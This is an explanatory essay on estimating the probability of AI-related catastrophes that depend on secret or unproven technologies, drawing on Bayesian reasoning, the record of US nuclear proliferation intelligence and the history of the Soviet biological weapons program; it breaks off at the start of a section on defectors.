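# Forecasting AI threats that depend on secret or unproven technologies

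## Why secret and unproven technologies are hard to forecast

Some of the ways artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a catastrophe depend on a technology that outsiders cannot examine. The technology may be in a classified government program or a company's unreleased model, or it may not exist because the laws of nature rule it out. Forecasters still have to estimate the probability of these threats, roughly as intelligence agencies have done for decades with foreign weapons programs, including a secret Soviet biological weapons program.

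A pathway is a chain of steps by which a technology could lead to a catastrophe. Its enabling technology is the one capability the pathway cannot work without. An undisclosed capability is one that someone has but has not made public.

Suppose a forecaster has to estimate the chance, within ten years, of a catastrophe that depends on a new way to break widely used encryption. No such method has been published, but a state laboratory is rumored to have one. The forecaster cannot visit the laboratory, and its staff are not allowed to confirm or deny anything. The forecaster should still give a probability between 0 and 1, but it is not obvious how to arrive at one.

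### Possible, and already built

People who argue about a secret or unproven technology tend to confuse whether it can exist with whether somebody already has it. Physics, biology or mathematics decides the first question, and anyone can work on it in public with a feasibility argument, meaning reasoning from known science about whether a technology can work. The second question is about budgets, staff and buildings, and the evidence comes from defectors, satellite pictures and purchasing records. Much of that evidence is of dual-use equipment, which serves both peaceful and military purposes, so seeing it does not settle which purpose the owner intends.

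People confuse the question of whether a technology can work with the question of whether someone has it. They take physicists' statements that it could work to mean that a state probably has it, and they take the lack of any known example to mean that it can't be built. Even solid proof that a state has a program doesn't show that the technology can work, because a state can spend money for twenty years on something that never does.

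The chance of a pathway therefore splits into three factors:

P(catastrophe) = P(possible) × P(built, given possible) × P(catastrophic use, given built)

If the three probabilities are given made-up values of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, their product is 0.0015, or about 1 in 670. The individual probabilities matter more than the product, because two forecasters can both arrive at 0.0015 for different reasons. One may think the technology looks physically unworkable, while the other thinks no owner would dare to use it. A convincing laboratory demonstration should change the first forecaster's estimate a great deal and the second's hardly at all.

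It is easy to forget the "given" in each factor. In the example above, the chance that somebody has the technology is 0.03, which already includes the doubt about the physics, so multiplying it by 0.3 again would count that doubt twice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses the standard security formula of risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, but with a similar caution. It treats the formula as a heuristic and not as a literal equation, because the factors are not independent when attackers adapt and defenses shift the weak points.

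A more basic objection is that some of the factors can't be given a well-founded probability. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a forecaster needs either past cases or a theory to reason from, and human extinction caused by AI offers neither. This objection is strong for the last factor but weaker for the middle one, because states have hidden many weapons programs, and their later exposure gives at least a rough base rate (how often something has happened in comparable cases). For the first factor, there is often a theory to reason from, but an argument that a technology is impossible can contain a mistake, so the probability should seldom be exactly zero. Splitting the pathway into factors shows where the objection applies but doesn't answer it, because the product is no better founded than its worst factor.

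### What silence is worth

Most of the time the forecaster's main piece of evidence is that nothing has turned up. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the value of that. Let p be the chance of a secret program before anyone looks, and let d be the chance that outsiders would have noticed a real one. If there is no program there is nothing to notice (the formula ignores false alarms). After silence, the chance of a program is

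p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

In a thousand imaginary worlds where p is 0.2, 200 contain a program and 800 do not. If d is 0.5, outsiders notice 100 of the 200 programs and miss the other 100. They therefore see no program in 900 worlds, 100 of which contain one, so seeing nothing lowers the chance of a program from 0.20 to 0.11. These values are illustrative, as are those in the table.

| Chance of noticing a real program (d) | After silence, starting from p = 0.2 | After silence, starting from p = 0.5 |
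|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

How much an absence of evidence should reassure forecasters depends on d, the probability that outsiders would detect a secret program if it existed. Silence is close to reassuring when d is 0.9, but it provides no information when d is 0, however long it lasts. The value of d is also a guess. It should be high for a program that needs mines, reactors and test explosions, and low for one that needs a dozen mathematicians. Past detections are a biased guide because the record omits programs that nobody ever found, which makes outsiders look more observant than they were.

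Testers can miss most of what a model can do even when they have direct access to it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. Other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests establish a minimum for a model's abilities, never a maximum.

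A forecaster who does not know d can average over its possible values. If d is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0, because the program might be perfectly hidden, the average is 0.45, and with p at 0.2 the formula gives 0.12. Further silence, however long, cannot bring the estimate below 0.11, because half of the initial probability that a program exists is assigned to a kind that would never be detected.

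The suspicious reply that a good program would be well hidden is partly right. In this example, silence raises the chance of perfect hiding, if there is a program, from 50% to 91%. But it also lowers the chance that there is a program at all, from 20% to 12%. It is a mistake to treat silence as evidence that the program exists, because under Bayes' rule, if a sighting would raise that probability, the lack of a sighting must lower it or leave it unchanged. Someone who takes sightings as proof of the program and silence as proof that it is well hidden holds a theory that no observation could refute.

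In 1976, a panel of outside experts known as Team B challenged the official US estimates of Soviet forces at the invitation of US intelligence leaders. The panel examined whether the Soviet Union could find American missile submarines by means other than sound. In its report, which the CIA released in 2007, Team B described a large Soviet research effort and said "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". Team B wrote that this could mean the Soviets had already deployed some such systems.

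The obvious alternative explanation is that the research had failed. Spending is evidence that somebody wants a technology, but if a decade of spending produces no visible result, the first factor, the probability that the technology is possible, should fall along with the second. Team B held the first factor fixed, which left secrecy as its only explanation for the missing system.

Team B had a fair complaint, because the agencies admitted in their official estimates to large gaps in their knowledge of Soviet research but still firmly forecast ten years of failure. Team B was surely correct to answer that the chance of success was not zero. The Soviet navy had fitted a wake detector to a submarine in 1969, though one such device fell far short of being able to find a whole missile fleet in the open ocean. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the Team B panel on Soviet objectives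 represented only one segment of opinion, but also that the official estimates still needed improvement.

Silence can point to a secret program only when people would otherwise have been talking. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for work on nuclear fission and found nothing from Britain, the United States or Germany for the previous two years. Because fission was the most exciting subject in physics, he concluded that the work must have gone secret. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) reports that he wrote to Stalin, who promptly set up a bomb program, but according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter.

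The reasoning holds up regardless. The formula above assumes that silence is certain when there is no program, which is not true here. If journals would fall silent with probability 0.9 given a secret program and 0.1 without one, silence raises the probability of a program from 0.2 to 0.69. Flyorov could not tell from the journals how far anyone had got. He also suspected the Germans, but when he went to Germany in 1945 with a Soviet mission, its members found that the German project had not advanced very far.

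### Four reasons for ignorance

How much silence is worth also depends on why the forecaster is in the dark.

State classification is the most familiar reason. The law punishes disclosure, and the secret can last for decades. But some outsiders may know a secret that is kept from the public. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.) So d depends on the observer, and is usually much lower for a newspaper reader than for a foreign intelligence service.

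Commercial secrecy tends to be shorter, because a company eventually wants to sell what it has. The same essay came out after the group's *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 but had been in draft for about a year. In it, the AI Futures Project author guesses that the public typically hears of a leading AI capability three to nine months after it first exists, and predicts that companies will try to hold AGI back for longer. Meanwhile, the company can use the model itself, a practice known as internal deployment. If the three-to-nine-month guess is roughly right, the forecaster's problem is mostly one of timing, because the capability will become public and what matters is what happens before then.

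Some researchers also withhold dangerous details by choice. The public may well know that a result exists but not how it was achieved, so forecasters know more about whether the technology is possible than about who else could reproduce it. The withholding can also be noticeable. During the Second World War, TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of journals, and that *The Physical Review* had so little left to print that it came out once a month instead of twice. Voluntary withholding is not always clearly separate from classification. The army eventually took control of these wartime restrictions, and APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement to the same journal's editor in which the army proposed to loosen them and let scientists publish what they had held back.

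The remaining possibility is that nobody knows the answer, in which case no leak, defector or declassification can supply it, and d has no meaning. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Assigning probabilities requires a list of outcomes, and nobody can list the unimagined events. The paper proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters price them, repeatedly, so that events move out of the unimagined group. This seems sensible, but nobody can say how much would remain in that group after any number of rounds.

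A single probability doesn't show how much the forecaster doesn't know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die of which only three faces have been seen, one with a star and two blank. The probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6, because one face has a star, and at most 4/6, because two faces don't. A best guess from the visible faces is 1/3. Lohn calls the lower bound belief and the upper bound plausibility. The gap between them reflects ignorance about the hidden faces, and looking at those faces would close it. Lohn also cites a study in which two groups put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001 and 0.25, a 250-fold difference, and suspects that some of the difference comes from people answering different questions.

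### How agencies and forecasters state their answers

An intelligence estimate is a formal judgment by intelligence agencies about something they cannot observe directly. The most formal American kind is the National Intelligence Estimate, which the agencies produce jointly. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, sets the rules for US analysts. They express likelihood using seven bands, such as "unlikely" (20–45%) and "likely" (55–80%). They must also separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations, account for possible deception when they describe their sources and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change their minds.

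Analysts must also separate likelihood from confidence, which concerns how good the basis for the judgment is. This is useful for secret programs, because a judgment that there is probably no program deserves more confidence when the agency has a source inside the ministry than when it has no information. However, the directive did not define the levels of confidence, and researchers at the National Intelligence University found that analysts and agencies use them inconsistently. The likelihood scale also starts at 1%, so it has no term for the 0.15% in the worked example or for the many catastrophe pathways that will fall below 1%.

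In public forecasting, someone writes a question with a deadline and names the evidence that will settle it, people give probabilities, and the question is resolved once the outcome is known. Over many questions, one can check a forecaster's calibration, or whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. With a secret technology, the first problem is resolving the question. If it can resolve "yes" only on public evidence, forecasters are estimating the chance that the program exists multiplied by the chance that, if it exists, it comes to light before the deadline. If those chances are 20% and 50%, the correct forecast is 10%, and a reader who takes that as the chance that the program exists underestimates it by half.

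## Nuclear weapons programs and the accuracy of US estimates

Nuclear weapons programs are the best test of how well governments judge secret technologies, because the facts about most of them eventually became known. Countries tested bombs, opened their plants to inspectors or gave up their programs, and the United States later declassified many of its estimates. Researchers have since compared those estimates with what happened. An underestimate is a judgment that a program was less advanced than it later proved to be, and an overestimate is the reverse.

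### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The Office of Reports and Estimates, which wrote national assessments for the early CIA, was responsible for predicting when that would happen. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how the office's predictions changed.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a bomb | Likeliest date |
|---|---|---|
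| October 1946 | 1950 | 1950 to 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | none given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | none given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

Even the earliest dates in the US estimates fell after the first Soviet nuclear test, and the date judged most likely was almost four years late. The estimates became less accurate with further study. The 1946 range began near the correct date, but later analysts moved their best guess to the end of that range, 1953. CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date after the test had taken place, three days before President Truman announced the test, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents.

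Other forecasts were no more accurate. British intelligence forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951. The historian Vince Houghton recounts in War on the Rocks that Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years, and that Truman thought they would never build one.

The analysts had little information about the Soviet program. Soviet physicists had stopped discussing nuclear work in public during the war, and by March 1948 CIA officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was leaving the country. So the analysts based their timetable on the American project. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the agency's director told Truman that analysts still had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience. That experience was a poor guide, because the Soviets had spies, captured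 German scientists and the information the Americans had published after the war. They also knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had needed to find out for themselves.

The director also told Truman that no information received since December 1947 had changed the argument. But the analysts gave a probable date in July, after declining to do so in December. In the meantime, they had also raised their estimate of the Soviet uranium supply. They therefore raised the number of bombs they expected by 1955, but did not change the date of the first one.

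The mistake was mainly about uranium. The Soviets were already mining low-grade ore in the Urals, which was good enough, but the United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had little of their own. Western analysts had no direct evidence of the Urals deposits, but they got a strong hint in January 1947, when an informant at a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of highly purified calcium a month. Only a nuclear program could use that much, and the whole United States made just three to five tons a year. Shipping papers later showed deliveries to a Soviet uranium plant.

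The analysts inferred from the calcium that the project was large. They believed the Soviets had too little uranium for a project of that size, so they concluded that it must be going badly. They could equally have concluded that the uranium surveys were wrong. Like Team B in 1976, they treated one belief as fixed and interpreted the new evidence to fit it.

People still disagree about why the analysts failed. One CIA scientist of the time blamed hubris, while Steury suggests that analysts with scientific training were not used to reports from informants. He also notes that the office wrote roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb. Houghton argues in *The Nuclear Spies* that the analysts failed because the United States had broken up the centralized wartime organization that correctly found Germany to be far from a bomb. *Book Review Roundtable*,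 by Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, counters that the Americans learned the truth about Germany by invading it and questioning its scientists, which was impossible in the Soviet Union. Lack of access seems a better explanation than Houghton's, but it cannot explain the failure over the calcium report, which the analysts already had.

### McNamara's list of eight

By early 1963 Britain and France also had nuclear weapons. That February the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, sent President Kennedy a secret study of which countries might get them next. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004) reproduces the study's main table and reports that McNamara thought eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973.

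| State | McNamara's rating of its motivation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| China | high | tested in October 1964 |
| Israel | moderate to high | almost certainly had weapons by 1973, but has never confirmed it |
| India | low, but depends on China | tested in May 1974 |
| South Africa | no rating in the table | began a crash program in 1973, built six weapons, then dismantled them |
| West Germany | moderate | no weapons |
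| Sweden | unclear | no weapons |
| Japan | very low, but depends on China | no weapons |
| Australia | low | no weapons |

Two of the eight states succeeded by the deadline, and India missed it by a year. Whether this was a bad forecast depends on what McNamara meant by "might". If he gave each state a 25% chance, he should have expected two successes, which is what happened, but if he thought each was more likely than not to succeed, he overestimated badly. Kennedy's public version was much less accurate. In March 1963 he warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

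McNamara's ratings of motivation were more accurate than his list. Among states that did not yet have the bomb, he rated four as moderately or highly motivated (China, Israel, West Germany and Egypt), and two of them had it within ten years. He rated ten as having low or very low motivation, and of these only India ever tested a weapon. He had correctly named a Chinese test as the condition for India's, which came after China's.

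The intelligence agencies were less alarmed than the president. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), a National Intelligence Estimate from that June, also named eight countries with the means to build weapons, but with Canada and Italy in place of Australia and South Africa. Analysts thought Canada could test a device within one or two years of deciding to, faster than any of the others that had not yet begun, but Canada never made that decision. The agencies believed that only China had started a weapons program and that Israel would probably try to develop weapons. They thought China might test in early 1964 but more likely in late 1964 or beyond, and it tested in October 1964.

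*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a Brookings study, surveyed six decades of proliferation forecasts and found that most were too pessimistic, with independent experts doing worse than the intelligence agencies. It also lists China as a case where intelligence estimates completely missed a country's progress, which is surprising because one forecast got the year right. A count of hits and misses can depend heavily on which estimate the scholar picks and what it is supposed to have predicted.

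### Two hundred judgments about intentions

A fairer test needs many estimates and a rule for scoring them. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) scored nearly 200 US assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions, written between 1957 and 1966 and usually looking ten years ahead. He counted an assessment as correct if analysts had given an event better than even odds and it happened, or worse than even odds and it did not. He excluded another 54 because words such as "could" and "might" made them impossible to score, and he would have had to exclude McNamara's list for the same reason.

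Nearly 80% of the testable assessments were correct, but accuracy changed sharply over the decade, as Miller reports in his *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*. The agencies were right 39% of the time in 1957 and 56% in 1958, but 92% in 1960 and more than 80% in 1961 and 1963. Miller scored a similar estimate from 1974 as 89% correct.

His percentages also make it possible to work out what kind of mistake the analysts were making.

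| What the analysts predicted | Correct in 1957–58 | Correct in 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| The country would seek or build nuclear weapons | 14 of 32 | 43 of 51 |
| It would not | 7 of 11 | 92 of 105 |

US estimates became more accurate after the 1950s mainly because the agencies raised fewer false alarms, in which they predicted a bomb that never came. False alarms fell from 42% of all assessments in the 1950s to 5% from 1960 onward, while missed cases fell only from 9% to 8%. False alarms made up 18 of the 22 mistakes in the earlier period and 8 of the 21 in the later one.

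The agencies were right 49% of the time in 1957–58, when a forecaster who always answered "no" would have been right 58% of the time. In the 1960s the agencies were right 87% of the time, compared with 64% for always answering "no". The early analysts were also overconfident. Of the 14 judgments from 1957–58 that Miller coded as certain, six were correct, compared with 29 of 31 in the later period.

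Some early errors look strange now. In 1957, US analysts gave Japan an even chance of building a bomb and were nearly certain that a growing number of countries would have one within a decade, according to the National Security Archive (2005). They also didn't know that France had already made its basic decisions about a bomb. A similar forecast that May by the State Department's intelligence office, published by the Wilson Center, was right about France but wrong about Sweden and West Germany.

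Miller attributes the improvement to the agencies learning from these failures. In October 1958, the board that approved the estimates reviewed that year's effort and found that it lacked information, and the State Department asked embassies to report more. Afterward, accuracy rose by about 70 percentage points for the countries that officials had identified as intelligence targets and by about 14 points for the rest. Miller also used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The score for the target countries fell from 0.52 to 0.065.

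Other explanations fit less well. Kennedy cared more about proliferation than his predecessor, but he took office after the improvement had begun. The first American spy satellites arrived in 1959, at about the right time, but they mostly photographed other countries' programs, and pictures of dual-use reactors were little help in judging intentions. The membership of the senior board hardly changed between 1958 and 1960, and the analysts' estimates did not become vaguer. Miller's case for learning is good, although the target countries had the most room to improve because they began with very bad scores.

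The effective sample is also smaller than 199 assessments, because the agencies assessed some countries repeatedly. West Germany and Japan account for 40 of the 199. An analyst who correctly judged in 1960 that West Germany would not build nuclear weapons could be right several more times by repeating that judgment in later estimates.

### Judging how far a program has got

Alex Bollfrass, a political scientist, compared American, British, West German and East German intelligence on foreign nuclear programs during the Cold War. He reports in Good Authority that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, with the Americans slightly ahead, while the German services were wrong about half the time. When the agencies were wrong, they usually thought a program was less advanced than it was. Since the 1960s, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates,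 though Bollfrass considers the claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war a major exception.

Given these two figures, very few of the estimates were overestimates. If 5% of estimates were wrong, for instance, about 4.5% would be underestimates and 0.5% overestimates. A forecaster should therefore trust a typical American estimate, while allowing for a small chance that the program is further along than estimated.

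The United States clearly underestimated Israel's nuclear program. It discovered the nuclear complex at Dimona only in late 1960, at least two years after major construction began and more than five years after Israel secretly committed to the program. In the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, Bollfrass shows that West and East German intelligence did even worse. As late as 1985, the West Germans were citing press reports of Israeli weapons and said they had no proof of their own, and the East Germans got much of their information from contacts in the West German government.

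The historians Avner Cohen and Bill Burr, whom Bollfrass quotes, argue that American pressure could have ended the project if the discovery had come a year or two earlier. That may be too hopeful, because Sokolski (2018), in *The Nuclear Proliferation Challenge*, concludes from eight case histories, including Israel's, that a lack of timely intelligence was rarely why the United States failed to act. Officials often had the evidence but gave other concerns priority.

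Other scholars conclude instead that the United States tended to overestimate nuclear programs. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published an article on American misjudgments of such programs in 2014. An earlier conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It finds that overestimates were much more common than underestimates or accurate estimates. *Weapons grade*, Koch's 2010 profile of Montgomery, reports nine overestimates in 16 cases, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

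The conference paper mostly blames policy, and to a lesser extent culture and organization. Montgomery gives the example of North Korea, where American warnings about a secret uranium program became more alarming in the early 2000s, just as relations between the two countries got worse. He thought the evidence for the program was weak. Analysts may also have their own reason to lean toward alarm. Joshua Rovner, one of the reviewers in Jackson and colleagues, notes that Groves repeatedly played down signs that Germany had no serious bomb project. In wartime, a false alarm would have done little harm, but missing a German bomb could have been a disaster.

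Later evidence weakened the North Korean example, however. In November 2010, months after Montgomery presented his findings, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working uranium enrichment plant. The episode shows that scholars can judge an estimate only against what they know at the time, so a correct warning about a program that is still hidden will look like an exaggeration. It does not prove that the earlier warnings were accurate about the program's scale or timing.

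### Why the counts disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Miller asks whether a country would want the bomb, and in the 1950s the agencies thought that far too many would. Yusuf examines forecasts of how far nuclear weapons would spread, and by that measure too, people who expected few new nuclear states did better. Bollfrass examines how well agencies tracked programs, where the risk is that a determined government hides its progress. Agencies can overestimate how many countries will try to build the bomb and also underestimate the progress of the few that do.

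Measured accuracy also depends on whether a study counts estimates or countries. Bollfrass reports the share of estimates that were correct, while Montgomery gives one verdict for each country. Suppose analysts assess a country's nuclear program 20 times. They get it right 18 times, underestimate it once, and overestimate it once, just before a war. They were right in 90% of their estimates, but a scholar who has to give the country a single verdict will probably remember the war and call the case an overestimate.

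Montgomery also studied only states thought to have pursued weapons. This leaves out the many countries that analysts correctly said were not pursuing them, which would raise the share of correct estimates in a broader sample. Many of the states studied never succeeded, and where their programs stalled, any forecast of steady progress turned out too high.

These differences do not fully explain the disagreement, because Bollfrass and Montgomery both judged technical progress and still disagree about which way the errors usually went. One possible reason is that estimates often contain two dates. In 1963, for example, analysts gave early 1964 as the earliest date for a Chinese test and late 1964 or beyond as the more likely one. A scholar would call this an overestimate if judging it by the first date, but correct if judging it by the second. Forecasters are therefore safer relying on the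 overall finding that American estimates were usually right than automatically correcting them in one direction.

### Inspections, promises and purchases

Bollfrass also found that intelligence estimates tended to be more accurate when inspections were stricter. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks civilian nuclear programs, carries out these inspections. Even if inspectors only check the accounts of declared plants, their presence makes it much harder to hide weapons work nearby.

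Selection may explain part of this, since a government with nothing to hide is more willing to accept strict inspections and is also easier to judge. North Korea is a useful case because it had something to hide. American analysts spotted its reactor in 1984, and the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985. *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Froscher, 2019) recounts that the CIA took its joining as a sign of peaceful intent, and that in 1989 the agency's analysts were still writing that the reactor might be for civilian power.

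North Korea then delayed the inspections required by the treaty until 1992. When inspectors arrived, it declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium. The inspectors took samples, which American experts helped analyze, and the results did not match the declaration. A few months of inspections had produced better evidence than eight years of watching from outside. US intelligence also gave the IAEA pictures of what looked like camouflaged waste sites, but North Korea refused to let inspectors see them.

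The treaty signature misled the analysts, but the long delay in signing the inspection agreement was informative. This fits Bollfrass's finding that diplomatic commitments were useful to analysts mainly because of what governments refused to accept. A state that signs a general promise but not the accompanying inspection agreement may want to keep the option of building weapons. By 1988 the CIA was saying that the delay deserved close attention, though it still saw no evidence of a weapons program.

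Errors were more common with large and complex programs, especially those that also produced nuclear energy. Bollfrass says collecting more information about these programs did not make up for the difficulty of assessing them. Estimates were also worse for countries that imported much of their equipment, which is odd because foreign purchases should be easier to track than domestic work. British and American intelligence watched the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan build his supply network and still underestimated Pakistan's progress.

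Montgomery argues that foreign help is often of poor quality and can even slow a nuclear program down. He names Libya and Iraq as countries that had a lot of assistance and still failed. If he is right, a list of purchases shows that a government wants a weapon, but not whether its engineers can make the parts work together. An analyst who relies on such a list could easily overestimate Libya and underestimate Pakistan.

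### Technologies that need no uranium

Analysts looking for a secret method of breaking encryption would lack much of what made nuclear estimates accurate. Even nuclear plants sometimes went unnoticed for a while, as Dimona did. Sokolski mentions that US intelligence also missed the early construction of a reactor in Syria. A research group in an ordinary office should be much harder to find.

By Miller's count, across the whole period, analysts were right in 57 (77%) of the 74 assessments in which the country went on to seek or build weapons. When they predicted that a country would not, they were right in 99 of 116 assessments. A "no" therefore left roughly a 15% chance that the country would seek or build weapons, compared with 37% across all assessments.

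If analysts facing a less visible technology caught only 30% of real programs (a made-up figure) and everything else stayed the same, then by Bayes' rule the chance of a program after a "no" would be 34%, barely below the 37% at the start. The same official "no" that was quite reassuring in the nuclear case would be nearly worthless. The starting figure would be different for another technology, and Miller was scoring intentions more than the detection of hidden plants, so this example only illustrates how quickly a "no" can lose its value.

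Nuclear inspection methods also transfer poorly to other technologies. IAEA inspectors can count nuclear material and compare the total with what a government has declared, but mathematical research has no equivalent material to count. AI is somewhere in between, because training the largest models takes big data centers that outsiders can see, but once a model exists, its owner can copy it and run it elsewhere with far less equipment.

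Judgments of motive should hold up better. The agencies improved in the 1960s largely by finding out what governments wanted, and McNamara's ratings of motivation were more useful than his list of states. Neither the improvement nor the ratings depended on photographs of plants. Timothy McDonnell, another of the reviewers in Jackson and colleagues, thinks the United States, Russia and China are in a similar intelligence contest today over quantum computing and AI. Motive rules out fewer candidates for those technologies, though, because almost every large state would like to read its rivals' messages, whereas most states that could have built a nuclear bomb decided they didn't want one.

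The Soviet case also shows that the second developer of a technology needs less time than the first, because it already knows that the goal can be reached and may have stolen or published hints about how. If a company or state announces a new method but keeps the details secret, forecasters should expect others to develop it in less time than the first developer took.

The learning that Miller describes would be much harder to repeat. Analysts in the 1950s could see within a few years that the predicted wave of new nuclear states had not arrived, and they could later check their dates against test explosions. Estimates are harder to check without a public test, as in Israel's case. In 1988, East German military intelligence stated that Israel had exactly 20 warheads ready for use, while East Germany's main spy service was still unsure that it had any. Israel has never disclosed its arsenal,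 so nobody can publicly verify either assessment.

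## The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union built the largest known biological weapons program, and began its biggest expansion around the time it signed a treaty banning such weapons. The program needed no uranium or nuclear tests, and its laboratories and factories looked much like those that make vaccines. Western intelligence agencies learned little about it until senior insiders defected.

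Soviet work on biological weapons began in 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a 1938 speech in which Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said that his country was fully prepared to use bacteriological weapons if its enemies used them first. Soviet leaders considered the speech a gross indiscretion. Western media reported it, but Western agencies still knew very little about the program between the world wars.

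In July 1969, Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons, and that November President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up its own. American and Soviet negotiators then settled the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention. They removed the British draft's ban on research and its system for verifying compliance, according to lecture slides by the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg, published by CISSM, a University of Maryland research center. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in April 1972, ratified it in 1975 and declared that it had no biological weapons.

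By then Soviet leaders had decided to build a bigger program, which would apply the new techniques of genetic engineering to weapons. Zilinskas dates the decision to 1969–1971 and the start of the expansion to about 1972.

### Biopreparat

In 1973 and 1974 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, set up the organization later known as Biopreparat, which officially did civilian biotechnology. Davis (1999) writes in *Nuclear Blindness* that Biopreparat had 52 sites and probably at least 50,000 staff at its height, and that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. The Ministry of Defense kept its own older laboratories, with perhaps another 15,000 people.

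These figures are rough. Some of the 52 sites were workshops, garages or fronts, and the CISSM slides list five main Biopreparat sites and 40 others. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, gives a total of 65,000 staff. That equals the sum of Davis's two numbers, so it may not be an independent count.

Even half that number of people would be hard to keep quiet. But Biopreparat made real civilian products, which gave it an innocent reason for its buildings and purchases. This made outsiders less likely to notice the program than forecasters would normally assume from its size.

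Biopreparat did not officially tell most of its staff what its institutes were for. It had three explanations of its work, and an employee's clearance determined which one he heard. It told employees with the lowest clearance that their institute did civilian research, and those at the next level that it secretly developed defenses against biological attack. Only employees with the highest clearance were told about the offensive purpose. At Vector, an institute with 4,200 staff, 30 people had that clearance. A spy service that recruited ten Vector employees at random would have had about a 7% chance of recruiting at least one of them.

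Many others must have guessed what the work was for. Igor Domaradski, who headed Biopreparat's research council, remarked that only a child could have failed to understand it. But a technician's guess is much less useful to an intelligence agency than a director's account of his orders.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected an accident at the Ministry of Defense's biological institute in the city, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

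The Carter and Reagan administrations made six or seven formal protests. Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the treaty and destroying détente. Between 1986 and 1988 a Soviet health official, Pyotr Burgasov, defended his government's explanation at a treaty meeting in Geneva and on a visit to the United States.

Many Western scientists accepted the Soviet explanation that bad meat had caused the outbreak, with some reason, since anthrax is a natural disease of livestock and people do catch it from infected animals. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found the explanation plausible in the 1980s, but he later led the team that disproved it. In a 1994 study in *Science*, the team mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military institute, a pattern that bad meat would not have produced.

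The 1979 outbreak in Sverdlovsk did not by itself show whether the cause was contaminated meat or a leak from a military institute, because either could have caused an anthrax outbreak. A map of the victims' addresses could have settled the question, but foreign scientists could not collect the addresses until after the Soviet Union collapsed. Even if they had correctly identified the cause in 1979, they would have learned little about Biopreparat, because the institute belonged to the separate military system.

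A death in Siberia in October 2026 has put outsiders in a similar position. Reuters' *What do we know about plague institute lab worker's death in Russia?* (2026) reports that a 28-year-old employee of the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Research Institute died of what officials called an unknown type of pneumonia. The authorities quarantined about 200 people. Russia's health watchdog said none of her contacts carried a relevant pathogen, while one regional governor said she "may" have died of plague. *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague* (Young, 2026) cites a biodefense expert on the anti-plague institutes, which have helped prevent outbreaks but also supported the Soviet weapons program.

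There is no public evidence of a laboratory accident in Irkutsk, let alone of weapons work. Russian officials would probably deny an accident whether or not one had happened, so their denial is weak evidence against one. The Sverdlovsk cover-up is a reason to distrust the denial, but it is not evidence that anything happened in Irkutsk.

### Two defectors and an admission

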